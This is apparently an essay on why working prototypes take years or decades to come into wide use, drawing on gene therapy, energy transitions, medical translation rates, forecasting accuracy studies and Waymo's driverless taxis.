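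**Gene therapy** only partly belongs on this list. In September 1990, doctors at the National Institutes of Health treated a four-year-old girl with a severe immune deficiency by returning her own blood cells to her with a working copy of the faulty gene added. She did well, but she was also taking a drug for the disease, so it was hard to tell how much the gene had helped. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial in Philadelphia after a violent immune reaction to the virus that carried the gene. A few years later, several children in European trials developed leukaemia because the virus used in those trials had inserted the new gene next to one that can cause cancer.

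Researchers spent much of the next decade developing safer viruses. The European Union approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States approved one for an inherited disease in 2017, 27 years after the first trial. American regulators have since approved more than a dozen, mostly for rare diseases and often at prices above $1 million. Approval hasn't guaranteed use. The first European product treated very few patients before its maker let the licence lapse in 2017, and Pfizer dropped a haemophilia therapy in 2025, less than a year after its American approval.

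A prototype that "never spread" usually just hasn't spread yet. A historian writing in 2005 would have put gene therapy among the failures, and high-temperature superconductors could still spread if fusion companies start buying superconducting tape in bulk. The verdict is final only for something like Concorde, which nobody makes any more.

### Five possible conditions for speed

The fast cases suggest five conditions that might shorten the lag. The table shows a rough judgement of which technologies met them at the time.

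| | Determined buyer | Urgent need | Existing infrastructure | Several routes at once | Replaces an older product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | no | no | yes | unplanned | partly |
| Penicillin | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly |
| Fission bomb | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly |
| mRNA vaccine | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Concorde | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| NS Savannah | yes | no | partly | no | yes |
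| Superconductors | no | no | partly | yes | yes |
| Gene therapy | no | for patients | partly | yes | no |

**A determined buyer** is neither necessary nor sufficient for a prototype to spread. X-rays spread without one, while Concorde and the Savannah didn't spread even though governments backed them. The difference between those two and the three emergency cases may be what the governments were buying. In the emergencies, governments wanted the product itself and paid for large quantities. The British and French governments paid to develop Concorde, but they needed foreign airlines to buy it and fly it at a profit.

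**Urgent need** fits the cases better. It makes people accept costs and risks they would normally refuse, such as building a factory for an unproven product. But it doesn't guarantee a working prototype. Researchers have worked urgently on an HIV vaccine since the mid-1980s, with ample funding and many different designs, and still don't have one. Patients with fatal inherited diseases desperately needed gene therapy, but there were too few of them to make it a national emergency.

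**Infrastructure** already existed, at least in part, for all four fast cases. Doctors gave the mRNA vaccines with ordinary syringes in a system that already vaccinated millions of people a year, although the first doses needed very cold freezers. AI weather forecasting, a more recent fast case, relied on existing weather data. But Concorde also had airports and air traffic control, so existing infrastructure seems helpful but not sufficient.

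Trying several approaches at once raises the chance that at least one works. If six independent approaches each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7^6, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%. The gain is much smaller if the approaches share a weakness. The United States backed six COVID-19 vaccines of three different types, but nearly all of them targeted the same spike protein, so an unsuitable target could have made those vaccines fail together. Many laboratories worked on superconductors in parallel, and most ran into the same problem of brittle ceramics.

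**Technologies meant to replace an older product** did worst in this comparison. They made up three of the four that stalled, while the fast ones did at least part of their job in a way nothing else could. Before X-rays were discovered in 1895, for example, a doctor had to find a fracture by moving the broken ends of the bone, which hurt. A replacement can sell to the old product's customers and use its infrastructure, but it also has to beat a product that works and that people have already paid for.

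Two other differences may matter more than the five conditions. The first is the size of the advantage to the user, which was huge for a nuclear submarine and small or negative for a nuclear cargo ship. The second is the kind of obstacle that remains once the prototype works. Penicillin was hard to produce in quantity, which larger tanks and better strains could fix. Concorde's fuel use and sonic boom came from flying so fast, so larger-scale production could not have fixed them.

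These explanations come from looking at the outcomes first, which makes it easy to find a difference that fits. Eight cases are also far too few to separate the effects of five conditions, particularly when three of the fast cases happened during a world war or a pandemic.

### Are fast energy transitions a special class?

Energy researchers have debated the same question using more cases. Vaclav Smil defends the traditional view that energy transitions take decades or longer. Oil, for example, took about 90 years after the first commercial American well to reach 25% of the world's energy supply. *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) sets out both sides and lists ten much faster transitions.

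| Place | Change | Years from 1% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Cars that run on petrol or ethanol | 1 |
| Kuwait | Oil | 2 |
| Indonesia | Gas stoves | 3 |
| Denmark | Combined heat and power | 3 |
| Sweden | Efficient lighting equipment in workplaces | 7 |
| China | Improved cookstoves | 8 |
| Netherlands | Natural gas | 10 |
| France | Nuclear electricity | 11 |
| Ontario | Coal power (from 25% down to zero) | 11 |
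| United States | Air conditioning | 16 |

Sovacool says these changes affected almost a billion people, but more than 80% of them lived in the two countries where households changed their cookstoves. In Indonesia, the government gave each household a free stove and gas cylinder and cut the subsidy on kerosene. The number of gas stoves rose from 3 million to 43 million in about three years.

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, reply that Sovacool compares different things. One of their objections is that Sovacool measures to a 25% share, while historical studies often measure to 50%. Grubler and colleagues say that stopping at 25% halves the time, so Sovacool's figures should be doubled.

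This correction is too large. On the logistic curve that they use themselves, the time from a share of *a* to a share of *b* is

[ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)) − ln(*a*/(1 − *a*))] / *q*

where *q* sets the speed of adoption. Going from 1% to 25% takes 3.5/*q* years and going from 1% to 50% takes 4.6/*q*, so the right factor is about 1.3. Leaving out Brazil and Kuwait, as they do, Sovacool's range of 3 to 16 years becomes roughly 4 to 21, not 6 to 32. The slow transitions they compare these with took 47 to 69 years, so the fast cases still look fast.

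Their other objections are stronger. The Brazilian figure counts new cars sold in a year, not cars on the road. By 2009 these "flex-fuel" cars made up about 90% of sales, but in 2010 they were 40% of registered cars, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. Catalytic converters show the same gap. American carmakers went from fitting them to almost no new cars to all new cars in under a year, but it took ten years for 80% of cars on the road to have one.

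Starting at 1% also leaves out what Grubler and colleagues call the *formative phase*, when makers test and improve a product that few people own. They cite a study of 16 energy technologies by Nuno Bento and Charlie Wilson, who found that this phase lasted 22 years on average, from the first regular commercial production to adoption by 2.5% of potential users. Nuclear power, jet aircraft and catalytic cracking (a method of refining oil) got through it relatively quickly. All three started around the Second World War with military customers who cared little about price, which fits the pattern of penicillin and the bomb.

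Many of Sovacool's cases also happened in places that adopted a technology after others had improved it. The measured time depends heavily on the starting date. Sovacool counts 11 years for French nuclear power, while Gross and colleagues, who start from the 1941 proposal to use uranium for power, count 39.

The most useful part of the critique for a forecaster concerns how much else has to change. Grubler and colleagues compare transport in the United States and the Soviet Union, measuring the years each change took to go from 10% to 90% of its final extent:

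| Change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives on existing railways | 12 | 13 |
| Improving existing track | 26 | 27 |
| Building the railway network | 54 | 37 |
| Building all transport networks together | 80 | 80 |

The two economies were run very differently, yet most of the times are nearly the same. The match for track improvements may be partly luck, since the improvement was chemically treated sleepers in one country and electrification in the other. But the order is plausible, and it helps explain why "replaces an older product" did so badly among the eight cases. Replacing one component of a working system can be fast, provided the replacement is better for the people who pay for it, which was true of diesel locomotives but not of Concorde.

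Grubler and colleagues summarise older studies of industrial innovations, in which adoption times ranged from 2 years for the tin can among American brewers to 52 years for a textile technology in Britain. Profit and cost also explained much of this variation, with innovations spreading faster when they were more profitable and needed less money up front.

Sovacool concedes much of this. He writes that the speed of a transition can depend less on what happened than on "what or when one counts", and that Brazil's took anywhere from one year to more than eight decades, depending on the count. Sovacool and Geels (2016), in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, answered the critics by asking researchers to focus on what accelerates diffusion. By 2025 the debate had largely shifted to that question. Sovacool, Geels and colleagues (2025), in *The acceleration of low-carbon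 transitions*, assume that several such transitions are speeding up and survey possible causes, from falling costs to public acceptance.

Grubler and colleagues are right that fast transitions are a special class, and forecasters shouldn't treat them as typical. But forecasters can partly tell in advance which transitions will be fast. In 2007, an observer could have known that Indonesia's gas stoves were a proven product, that the government was giving them away and that users would get cleaner kitchens.

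Such conditions still don't guarantee success. Grubler and colleagues mention India, where years of efforts to replace traditional stoves had produced nothing comparable by the time they wrote. In May 2016 the Indian government began a large programme that handed out 80 million gas connections in little more than three years. Many households kept cooking with wood as well as gas because they couldn't afford regular refills, so adoption again rose much faster than intensity of use.

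### How often promising findings fail

Neither Sovacool's ten cases nor the eight above can show how often a new technology fails, because people chose them knowing the outcome. A better method is to list promising results when they are new and follow all of them. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) did this for medicine in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*. They searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading journals, found 101 articles that clearly promised a new treatment or way of preventing disease, and checked what had become of them by October 2002.

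| Stage reached | Findings | Share of all 101 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in a randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one favourable trial | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| Licensed for use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| In extensive use | 1 | 1% | 20% |

The percentages are imprecise because so few findings succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the licensed share is about 2% to 11%. The largest drop came at the start, when nearly three-quarters of the findings never reached a randomised trial.

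The rate that applies to a "working prototype" depends on what counts as one. Most of the 101 findings were at an earlier stage than a prototype, so 5% is too low for a treatment that has already worked in patients. Of the 19 treatments with a favourable trial, 5 were licensed and 1 came into extensive use. The rate is low again if the prototype is a successful animal experiment, like the one with penicillin in 1940. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) pooled reviews from many fields of medicine and found that about one in twenty treatments tested in animals were approved for use in people.

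Results for injuries are no better. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents, found that 20% had led to human trials. Among 83 drug therapies that reached human trials and had enough data to judge, only three were clear successes, meaning new drugs approved for the purpose the researchers had tested. Another 29 had approval for something else, but counting them as successes would be misleading because many were existing medicines, such as statins, that researchers had tried on a new problem.

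Twenty years may also be too short a time to judge. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* discusses a 2008 follow-up in which some of the same researchers traced prominent treatments back to their first descriptions. The median time from first description to a highly cited study claiming that the treatment worked in people was 24 years. If half of all eventual successes take longer than the follow-up period, the true success rate could be around 10% rather than 5%. The 10% figure is probably too high, because Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that a technology without a published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later.

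The strongest predictor of human testing was a company's involvement in the original research. When an author worked in industry, testing came about eight times as fast, with a confidence interval from 3 to 19. Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises* (2004), suggests that companies mostly develop ideas they have worked on from the beginning and rarely pick up those of independent academics. That would support the idea that a determined backer speeds up development. But companies may also choose to join the projects closest to a product, in which case their involvement partly reflects a project's good prospects rather than causing its progress.

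The strength of an early result seems to be a poor guide to what happens next. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments that researchers had tried in animals. The treatments later tested in humans had reduced brain damage in the animals about as much as the others had.

Failure rates for software or machinery could be much lower than for drugs, which have to work in a body that nobody designed and satisfy a regulator before anyone can sell them. Comparable counts are hard to find outside medicine, partly because nobody keeps a register of prototypes. Patents are the closest substitute, and Edgerton reports that owners have kept 10% or less of them in force for the full term. But a patent can cover an idea that nobody has built, and an owner may stop paying the fees on a successful invention because something better has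 replaced it.

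## Why the length of the lag is hard to predict

Even a forecaster who understood every cause of delay would struggle to predict the lag for a particular technology. The uncertainties of successive stages add up, one late component can delay all the others, and a small error in estimating a cost trend can shift the predicted date by many years. Forecasters have both badly overestimated and badly underestimated the lag.

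### Adding up uncertain stages

Suppose a prototype works and three stages remain: turning it into a product, getting people to use it, and reorganising work to benefit from it. A forecaster's best guess for each stage is 6 years, with a typical error of a factor of two, so each stage has about a two-in-three chance of taking between 3 and 12 years.

A *lognormal distribution* describes this kind of uncertainty. The logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, here with a median of ln 6 and a standard deviation (σ) of ln 2, or about 0.69. The distribution suits durations because a six-year stage can overrun by ten years but can't finish ten years early.

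An 80% range leaves out the shortest tenth and the longest tenth of outcomes. On a bell curve, the ends of that range lie 1.28 standard deviations from the middle, so the range for one stage is

6 × e^(±1.28 × 0.69)

or about 2.5 to 15 years.

The range for the total lag depends on how correlated the stages are. If they are perfectly correlated, every stage is slower or faster by the same factor, so the total is three times the length of one stage. The median total is then 18 years, with an 80% range of about 7 to 44 years.

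If the three stages are independent, a quick stage often partly offsets a slow one. Each stage has a standard deviation of about 6 years. The variances of independent stages add, so the total has a standard deviation of 6 × √3, or about 10 years, instead of the 18 it would have if the stages were perfectly correlated. No exact formula gives the range for a sum of lognormals, but a simulation or a standard approximation puts it at about 12 to 36 years.

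| | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 6 | 2.5 to 15 |
| Three independent stages | 21 | 12 to 36 |
| Three stages that move together | 18 | 7 to 44 |

If the three stages are independent, the median total is 21 years, compared with 18 from adding the best guesses for each stage, because overruns are larger than savings. Three stages give three chances of a long overrun, so the total usually includes at least part of one. A planner who adds up the best guesses will be too optimistic more often than not, even if every guess is sound.

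The length of the first stage also affects the forecast differently in the two cases. If that stage takes 12 years instead of 6, a forecaster who thinks the stages are independent should expect about 13 more years, while one who thinks they move together should expect 24 more.

Real technologies probably fall somewhere in between. A weak advantage over older products can slow every stage, and a war can speed them all up, as it did for penicillin. But in the NASA aeronautics projects, early speed had almost no relation to speed after the prototype stage. The example also assumes that the technology eventually succeeds, which is the largest uncertainty for many prototypes.

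### The slowest component and the price to beat

A stage ends only when its slowest component is ready. Suppose a product needs four new components, and the time until each is ready follows the same lognormal distribution as before, with a median of 6 years. If these times are independent, the chance that all four components are ready within 6 years is 0.5^4, or about 6%, and the median wait for the whole set is 12 years. Speeding up three of them may not shorten the wait. The median falls if the components tend to be early or late together, but a forecaster who tracks only the most impressive component will still usually expect the product too soon.

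Cost is a common example of a component that arrives late. If use takes off once the cost falls below some threshold, the wait is

years = ln(cost today / threshold) / −ln(1 − annual fall)

For a product that costs ten times too much, modest differences in the annual fall change the date greatly:

| Annual fall in cost | 5% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until the cost is a tenth of today's | 45 | 32 | 22 | 17 |

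Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far such trends can be trusted. They took cost records for 53 technologies, pretended not to know the later years, and extended the trend of the previous five years up to 20 years ahead. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to check. The average squared error, measured on the logarithm of cost, grew roughly in proportion to

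τ + τ²/*m*

where τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past years used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random yearly shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the slope, an error that grows with every year ahead. With five years of data, the expression equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. Taking square roots, the typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years.

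Longer records make forecasting easier. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of solar module prices, which had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, to forecast that the decline would probably continue. They still estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The threshold can also move, because the price of the existing technology can change. The real price of coal, for example, has varied about threefold over 150 years, with no long-term trend. For a rival that gets 10% cheaper each year, a threefold change in that price equals about ten years of progress. And the new technology may not get cheaper at all. For several decades, American forecasts of nuclear power's cost were too low by a factor of about three, while the actual cost rose.

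### Events outside the technology

Wars, accidents and laws can change the pace of deployment even when the device stays the same. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* gives a recent example from space tourism. At the end of 2025, the rocket company Blue Origin was planning to expand its short tourist flights to the edge of space. Then a new head of NASA welcomed competition to land the next astronauts on the Moon, and in January 2026 the company paused the tourist flights for two years to work on the Moon landing.

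Laws can also create misleading short-term trends. Battery-electric cars reached a record 10.5% of American car sales in the third quarter of 2025 because buyers hurried to claim a federal tax credit that ended on 30 September. Sales then fell, so a forecast that extended that quarter's growth would have been too high.

Brooks thinks outside events usually delay deployment but that very bad ones, such as wars, sometimes speed it up. The fast cases, which also include a pandemic, fit this, but a forecaster can't know when the next emergency will come.

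### Famous errors in both directions

In 1901, after disappointing trials with gliders, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, although he knew as much about the problem as anyone. The brothers flew two years later, and Wilbur acknowledged his mistake in a 1908 speech.

Ernest Rutherford had similar expertise when he dismissed atomic power on 11 September 1933. He said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", according to the next day's *Times*, as reproduced by Today in Science History. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, defends the remark as reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from an accelerator, which is a hopelessly inefficient way to get energy. Reactors use a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others.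 Fission was not discovered until 1938, but the first reactor ran in 1942 and the first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956.

So Rutherford was right about the method he knew but wrong about atomic power in general. His error and Wright's both concern the invention gap, so they are evidence that a prototype can arrive much sooner than experts expect, but not that deployment will then be quick.

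Forecasts can also be too optimistic, and those for fusion power are among the best-known examples. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 an American experiment finally got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it. But the lasers had drawn roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released, and no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to the public. Supporters of fusion reply that governments never paid for the programmes that the early forecasts assumed. That may be true, but anyone forecasting a date also has to predict the funding.

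Self-driving cars are a better test of deployment forecasts, because working prototypes already existed when companies made their promises. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) tracks 20 predictions that Brooks had collected by 2017, mostly from senior executives. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his reading none had come true. Executives who are raising money or selling cars have reasons to name early dates, so this record is better evidence about company promises than about what a neutral expert would have forecast.

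### How accurate are technology forecasts?

People remember these cases because the errors were so large. To estimate how often forecasts are wrong, researchers have to collect many of them, whether or not they turned out to be right.

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel to judge 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as likely by 2000. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

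In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine possible influences on forecast accuracy and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a significant effect. They counted a forecast as right if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, would be right if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

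*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 1990s forecasts of the weapons and equipment of 2020 and found a far better record.

| Study | Technology forecasts | What counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
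| Albright | 100, for 2000 | Panel judged it good and timely | under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | Within 30% of the period | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more years ahead | Within 30% of the period | 14% |
| Mullins | 128, at least 10 years ahead | Within 30% of the period | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for 2020 | A system existed by 2020 | 76% |

Kott and Perconti found a high score partly because their test was easier. They counted a forecast as true if anyone in the world had built and qualified such a system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, regardless of how many armies had bought it or whether it had arrived 15 years early. They chose this rule because armies often wait for a conflict before buying new equipment in quantity. Their score is therefore evidence that people can forecast which systems will exist, but little evidence that they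 can forecast when such systems will be in wide use. Forecasts about information technologies again did better, averaging 0.87 compared with 0.65 for physical technologies.

One of Mullins's examples illustrates the same distinction. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but one that they would be commonplace by then did not.

Kott and Perconti also describe TechCast, a project that forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrial countries. At a ten-year horizon, its average errors were reportedly only three years in one direction and one year in the other. However, the checks seem to have relied on experts' opinions about adoption rather than on counts of users. A technology ten years from 30% adoption is also often already on sale, which makes the forecast easier.

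In Mullins's study, which also covered subjects such as population and energy, forecasts that extended numerical trends were right 48% of the time, while those that came from asking experts were right 16% of the time. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 document, however, so the low score may reflect that document more than experts in general.

Mullins estimates that random guessing would score 21% and concludes that every method beats it. The statistical test doesn't support this conclusion for the experts, because failing to show that they did worse than guessing is not evidence that they did better.

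She also concludes that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. But she could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened, which covers 236 of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis. This leaves out forecasts of things that never arrived, including the most over-optimistic ones. Among the expert forecasts, the 19 events with a known date came six years sooner than predicted on average, but the other 39 have no date. An expert can therefore be too pessimistic about the technologies that succeed while being too optimistic about the rest.

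Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study but still concluded, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), that past forecasts reveal little about accuracy. Many are too vague to check, and few forecasters said how confident they were. There is usually no baseline to show how hard the questions were, and he finds the random-guess baselines unconvincing. One forecast from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Measuring a lag raises the same problem of defining widespread use.

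### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks avoided some of these problems. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and a few "not in my lifetime". In his latest review, from mid-2026, he graded seven more, some up to 18 months early because he thought the outcome was already clear, which left 19 open.

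His own verdict in January 2026 was that the predictions had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. His errors go both ways:

- He expected electric cars to reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.
- He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. Neither company in the business is currently flying tourists.
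- He expected a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points no earlier than 2032. By his account, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this eight years earlier.
- He made no prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and did not foresee its growth, from 46 launches in total by the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later.

Brooks doesn't fully accept that he was wrong about taxis, because people at Waymo can still give the cars instructions remotely. He has a point about the technology, but passengers can now take the ride that he thought was at least 14 years away.

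The format of Brooks's predictions also makes his record look better than it is. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes too soon, so it still counts as correct if the technology takes a century. His electric-car prediction is formally correct even though he calls it "probably wildly optimistic". His record is good evidence that the dates promised in the late 2010s were too early, but much weaker evidence that he or anyone else can predict when something will happen.

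### Choosing a reference class

If the details of a project are such a poor guide, a forecaster can start from similar past cases instead. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this approach in the 1970s, and planners now use it for large construction projects under the name *reference-class forecasting*. The forecaster chooses a class of comparable cases, uses the distribution of how long they took as the starting estimate, and then adjusts for what is special about the new case. The method corrects for the habit of imagining only how a plan could go right, and the historical figures include delays that nobody foresaw.

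The weakness of forecasting from a class of past technologies is that the forecast depends on the class chosen. A driverless lorry, for example, is both a vehicle and a computer, so it could reasonably be put in either class. In Fink and colleagues' data, cars, lorries and electric cars have average adoption lags of 37 to 39 years, while personal computers, mobile phones, the internet and the three generations of phone network average between 2 and 14. The two forecasts therefore differ by more than twenty years.

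Basing the estimate on every technology avoids having to choose which ones to include, but the resulting range is too wide to be of much use. The middle 80% of lags in the data run from 7 to 81 years.

Fink and colleagues measured how much of this variation comes from the technology and how much from the country. They compared 1,275 estimated lags with what one would predict from the technology alone, the country alone, or both:

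| What the forecaster knows | Share of variation explained | Typical error left, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall average | 0% | 35 |
| The country | 28% | 30 |
| The technology | 58% | 23 |
| Both | 72% | 19 |

The last column shows the error that remains, which is the standard deviation of the lags (about 35 years) multiplied by the square root of the unexplained share. The separate shares add up to more than 72% because the data cover different technologies in different countries, so the two effects overlap.

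The most informative fact for predicting a technology's lag is its average lag elsewhere, but a new technology doesn't have that average yet. Knowing the country narrows the error only from 35 years to 30.

Knowing the year a technology was invented helps forecasters somewhat, because later inventions have had shorter lags. In the worldwide data, the year explains 47% of the variation in the logarithm of the lag. But those data are missing slow adopters of recent technologies, which exaggerates the trend. Within advanced economies, where new technologies usually start, the year explains only 20%.

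## AI systems between the test and dependable use

AI weather models went from research papers to daily use by official forecasters in about three years. Self-driving cars took 33 years to get from a demonstration on a German motorway to a public driverless taxi service, and they are still rare. Medical AI and AI for software and office work fall in between. Slow testing, cautious regulators or awkward working conditions delayed some of these systems after they worked. Others passed a test that measured the wrong thing, so they weren't yet working prototypes for the intended job.

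### Self-driving cars

In 1987 Brooks attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had developed the car, which used cameras and computers to control its steering and speed. In 1995 a Mercedes that his team had converted travelled from Munich to Denmark. The computer drove about 95% of the distance, and a human had to intervene every 9 km on average.

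The next famous test was the Urban Challenge of 2007, a race that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held on a disused air base in California. Six of the eleven finalists completed a course of about 60 miles among other moving cars. But the organisers left out pedestrians and traffic lights, and gave every team a digital map of the roads in advance.

Google started its own self-driving car project in 2009, and Brooks rode in one of its cars on a California freeway in 2012. In 2015 the company sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin with nobody else in the car. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

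| Possible starting point | Year | Years until the public service of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Dickmanns's car on a motorway | 1987 | 33 |
| DARPA Urban Challenge | 2007 | 13 |
| Brooks's ride in a Google car | 2012 | 8 |
| Ride with no driver on public roads | 2015 | 5 |

Only the 2015 ride did the whole task of a driverless taxi, and the company had chosen the route. If that ride was the prototype, the innovation gap was five years, which is short by historical standards. A forecaster who instead treated the 1987 car as the prototype and added Gross and colleagues' median of 18 years to first sale would have expected driverless taxis in 2005.

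Use has grown quickly since 2020, from a very low base. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles without a driver. Waymo says the total had passed 270 million by the end of June 2026. The service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) lists 15 metropolitan areas a month later.

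Waymo's latest recalls appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). American households had 258 million vehicles in 2014, or roughly 57,000 for every Waymo. The company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). They would still be a tiny share of the country's cars, but they could provide a substantial share of taxi rides in a few cities.

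### Are the cars safe enough?

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Because companies have to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, the researchers kept only crashes from the companies' reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

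That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, which was 4.06 according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Because there were only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, allowing for chance alone. By city, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

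Waymo analyzed a longer period and reports 82% fewer injury crashes, close to the 81% that IIHS found. It also reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes. The company has an interest in these figures, but the independent study makes the main result hard to dismiss. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because those companies don't publish their mileage.

By 2024 the cars were safer than human drivers on the roads where they operated, yet there were only a few thousand of them two years later. Some of the delay comes from having to build cars and depots, but much of it comes from serious failures that are too rare to find in a small trial.

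### Rare events

Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo came close to that mileage only in mid-2026, and it used several versions of its software along the way, so the total isn't a test of one unchanged system.

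Driving into freeway roadworks is a good example of a rare failure. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after more than a dozen incidents in which they entered closed construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It paused freeway trips, updated the software and resumed the trips at the end of July. Between 1 October and 9 November there were 11 more incidents involving closed lanes. Nobody was hurt, but California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. By late November it still had no permanent fix.

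These incidents were rare. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At that pace it would have driven over 14 million miles in California alone during those 40 days, so there was less than one incident per million miles of all driving, though the rate per freeway mile was higher. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would have had one incident every four months or more, on average.

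A fix for a rare fault is also hard to verify. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations that federal investigators are now examining happened after that update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Another recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's signal and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked, a sequence that few test engineers would have thought to stage.

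Some failures appear only when many cars are in service. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. So many cars asked at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions. The confirmation requests had worked during smaller power cuts. As Brooks points out, they were a precaution from early testing that Waymo had kept in large-scale service.

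Remote staff still routinely help the cars. In the third quarter of 2026 they did so 161,824 times in California, about four times per 100 rides or once every 206 miles. That is far less often than one human intervention every 9 km, although a remote hint is not the same as a driver grabbing the wheel. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business makes money. Driving without passengers is another cost, and it made up 47.9% of the cars' miles that quarter, up from 41.1% the quarter before.

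### Approval in stages

Companies and regulators expand the service in steps and watch what happens, because nobody can test for every rare event in advance. In a new city, Waymo first drives with a specialist in the car, then carries its own employees without one, then admits people from a waiting list, and finally opens the app to everyone. In Houston and Dallas, the move from the waiting list to open access took about six months. Freeways and airports are separate steps with their own tests.

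Waymo's later launches have been faster than its first. In the Phoenix area, it took about three years to get from its first tests without a driver, in late 2017, to a service open to the public. As of 8 July 2026, it was about to start driverless rides for employees in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and by 2 September it was admitting members of the public there. Most of the original lag was therefore time spent getting the system to work at all, which doesn't have to be repeated in later cities.

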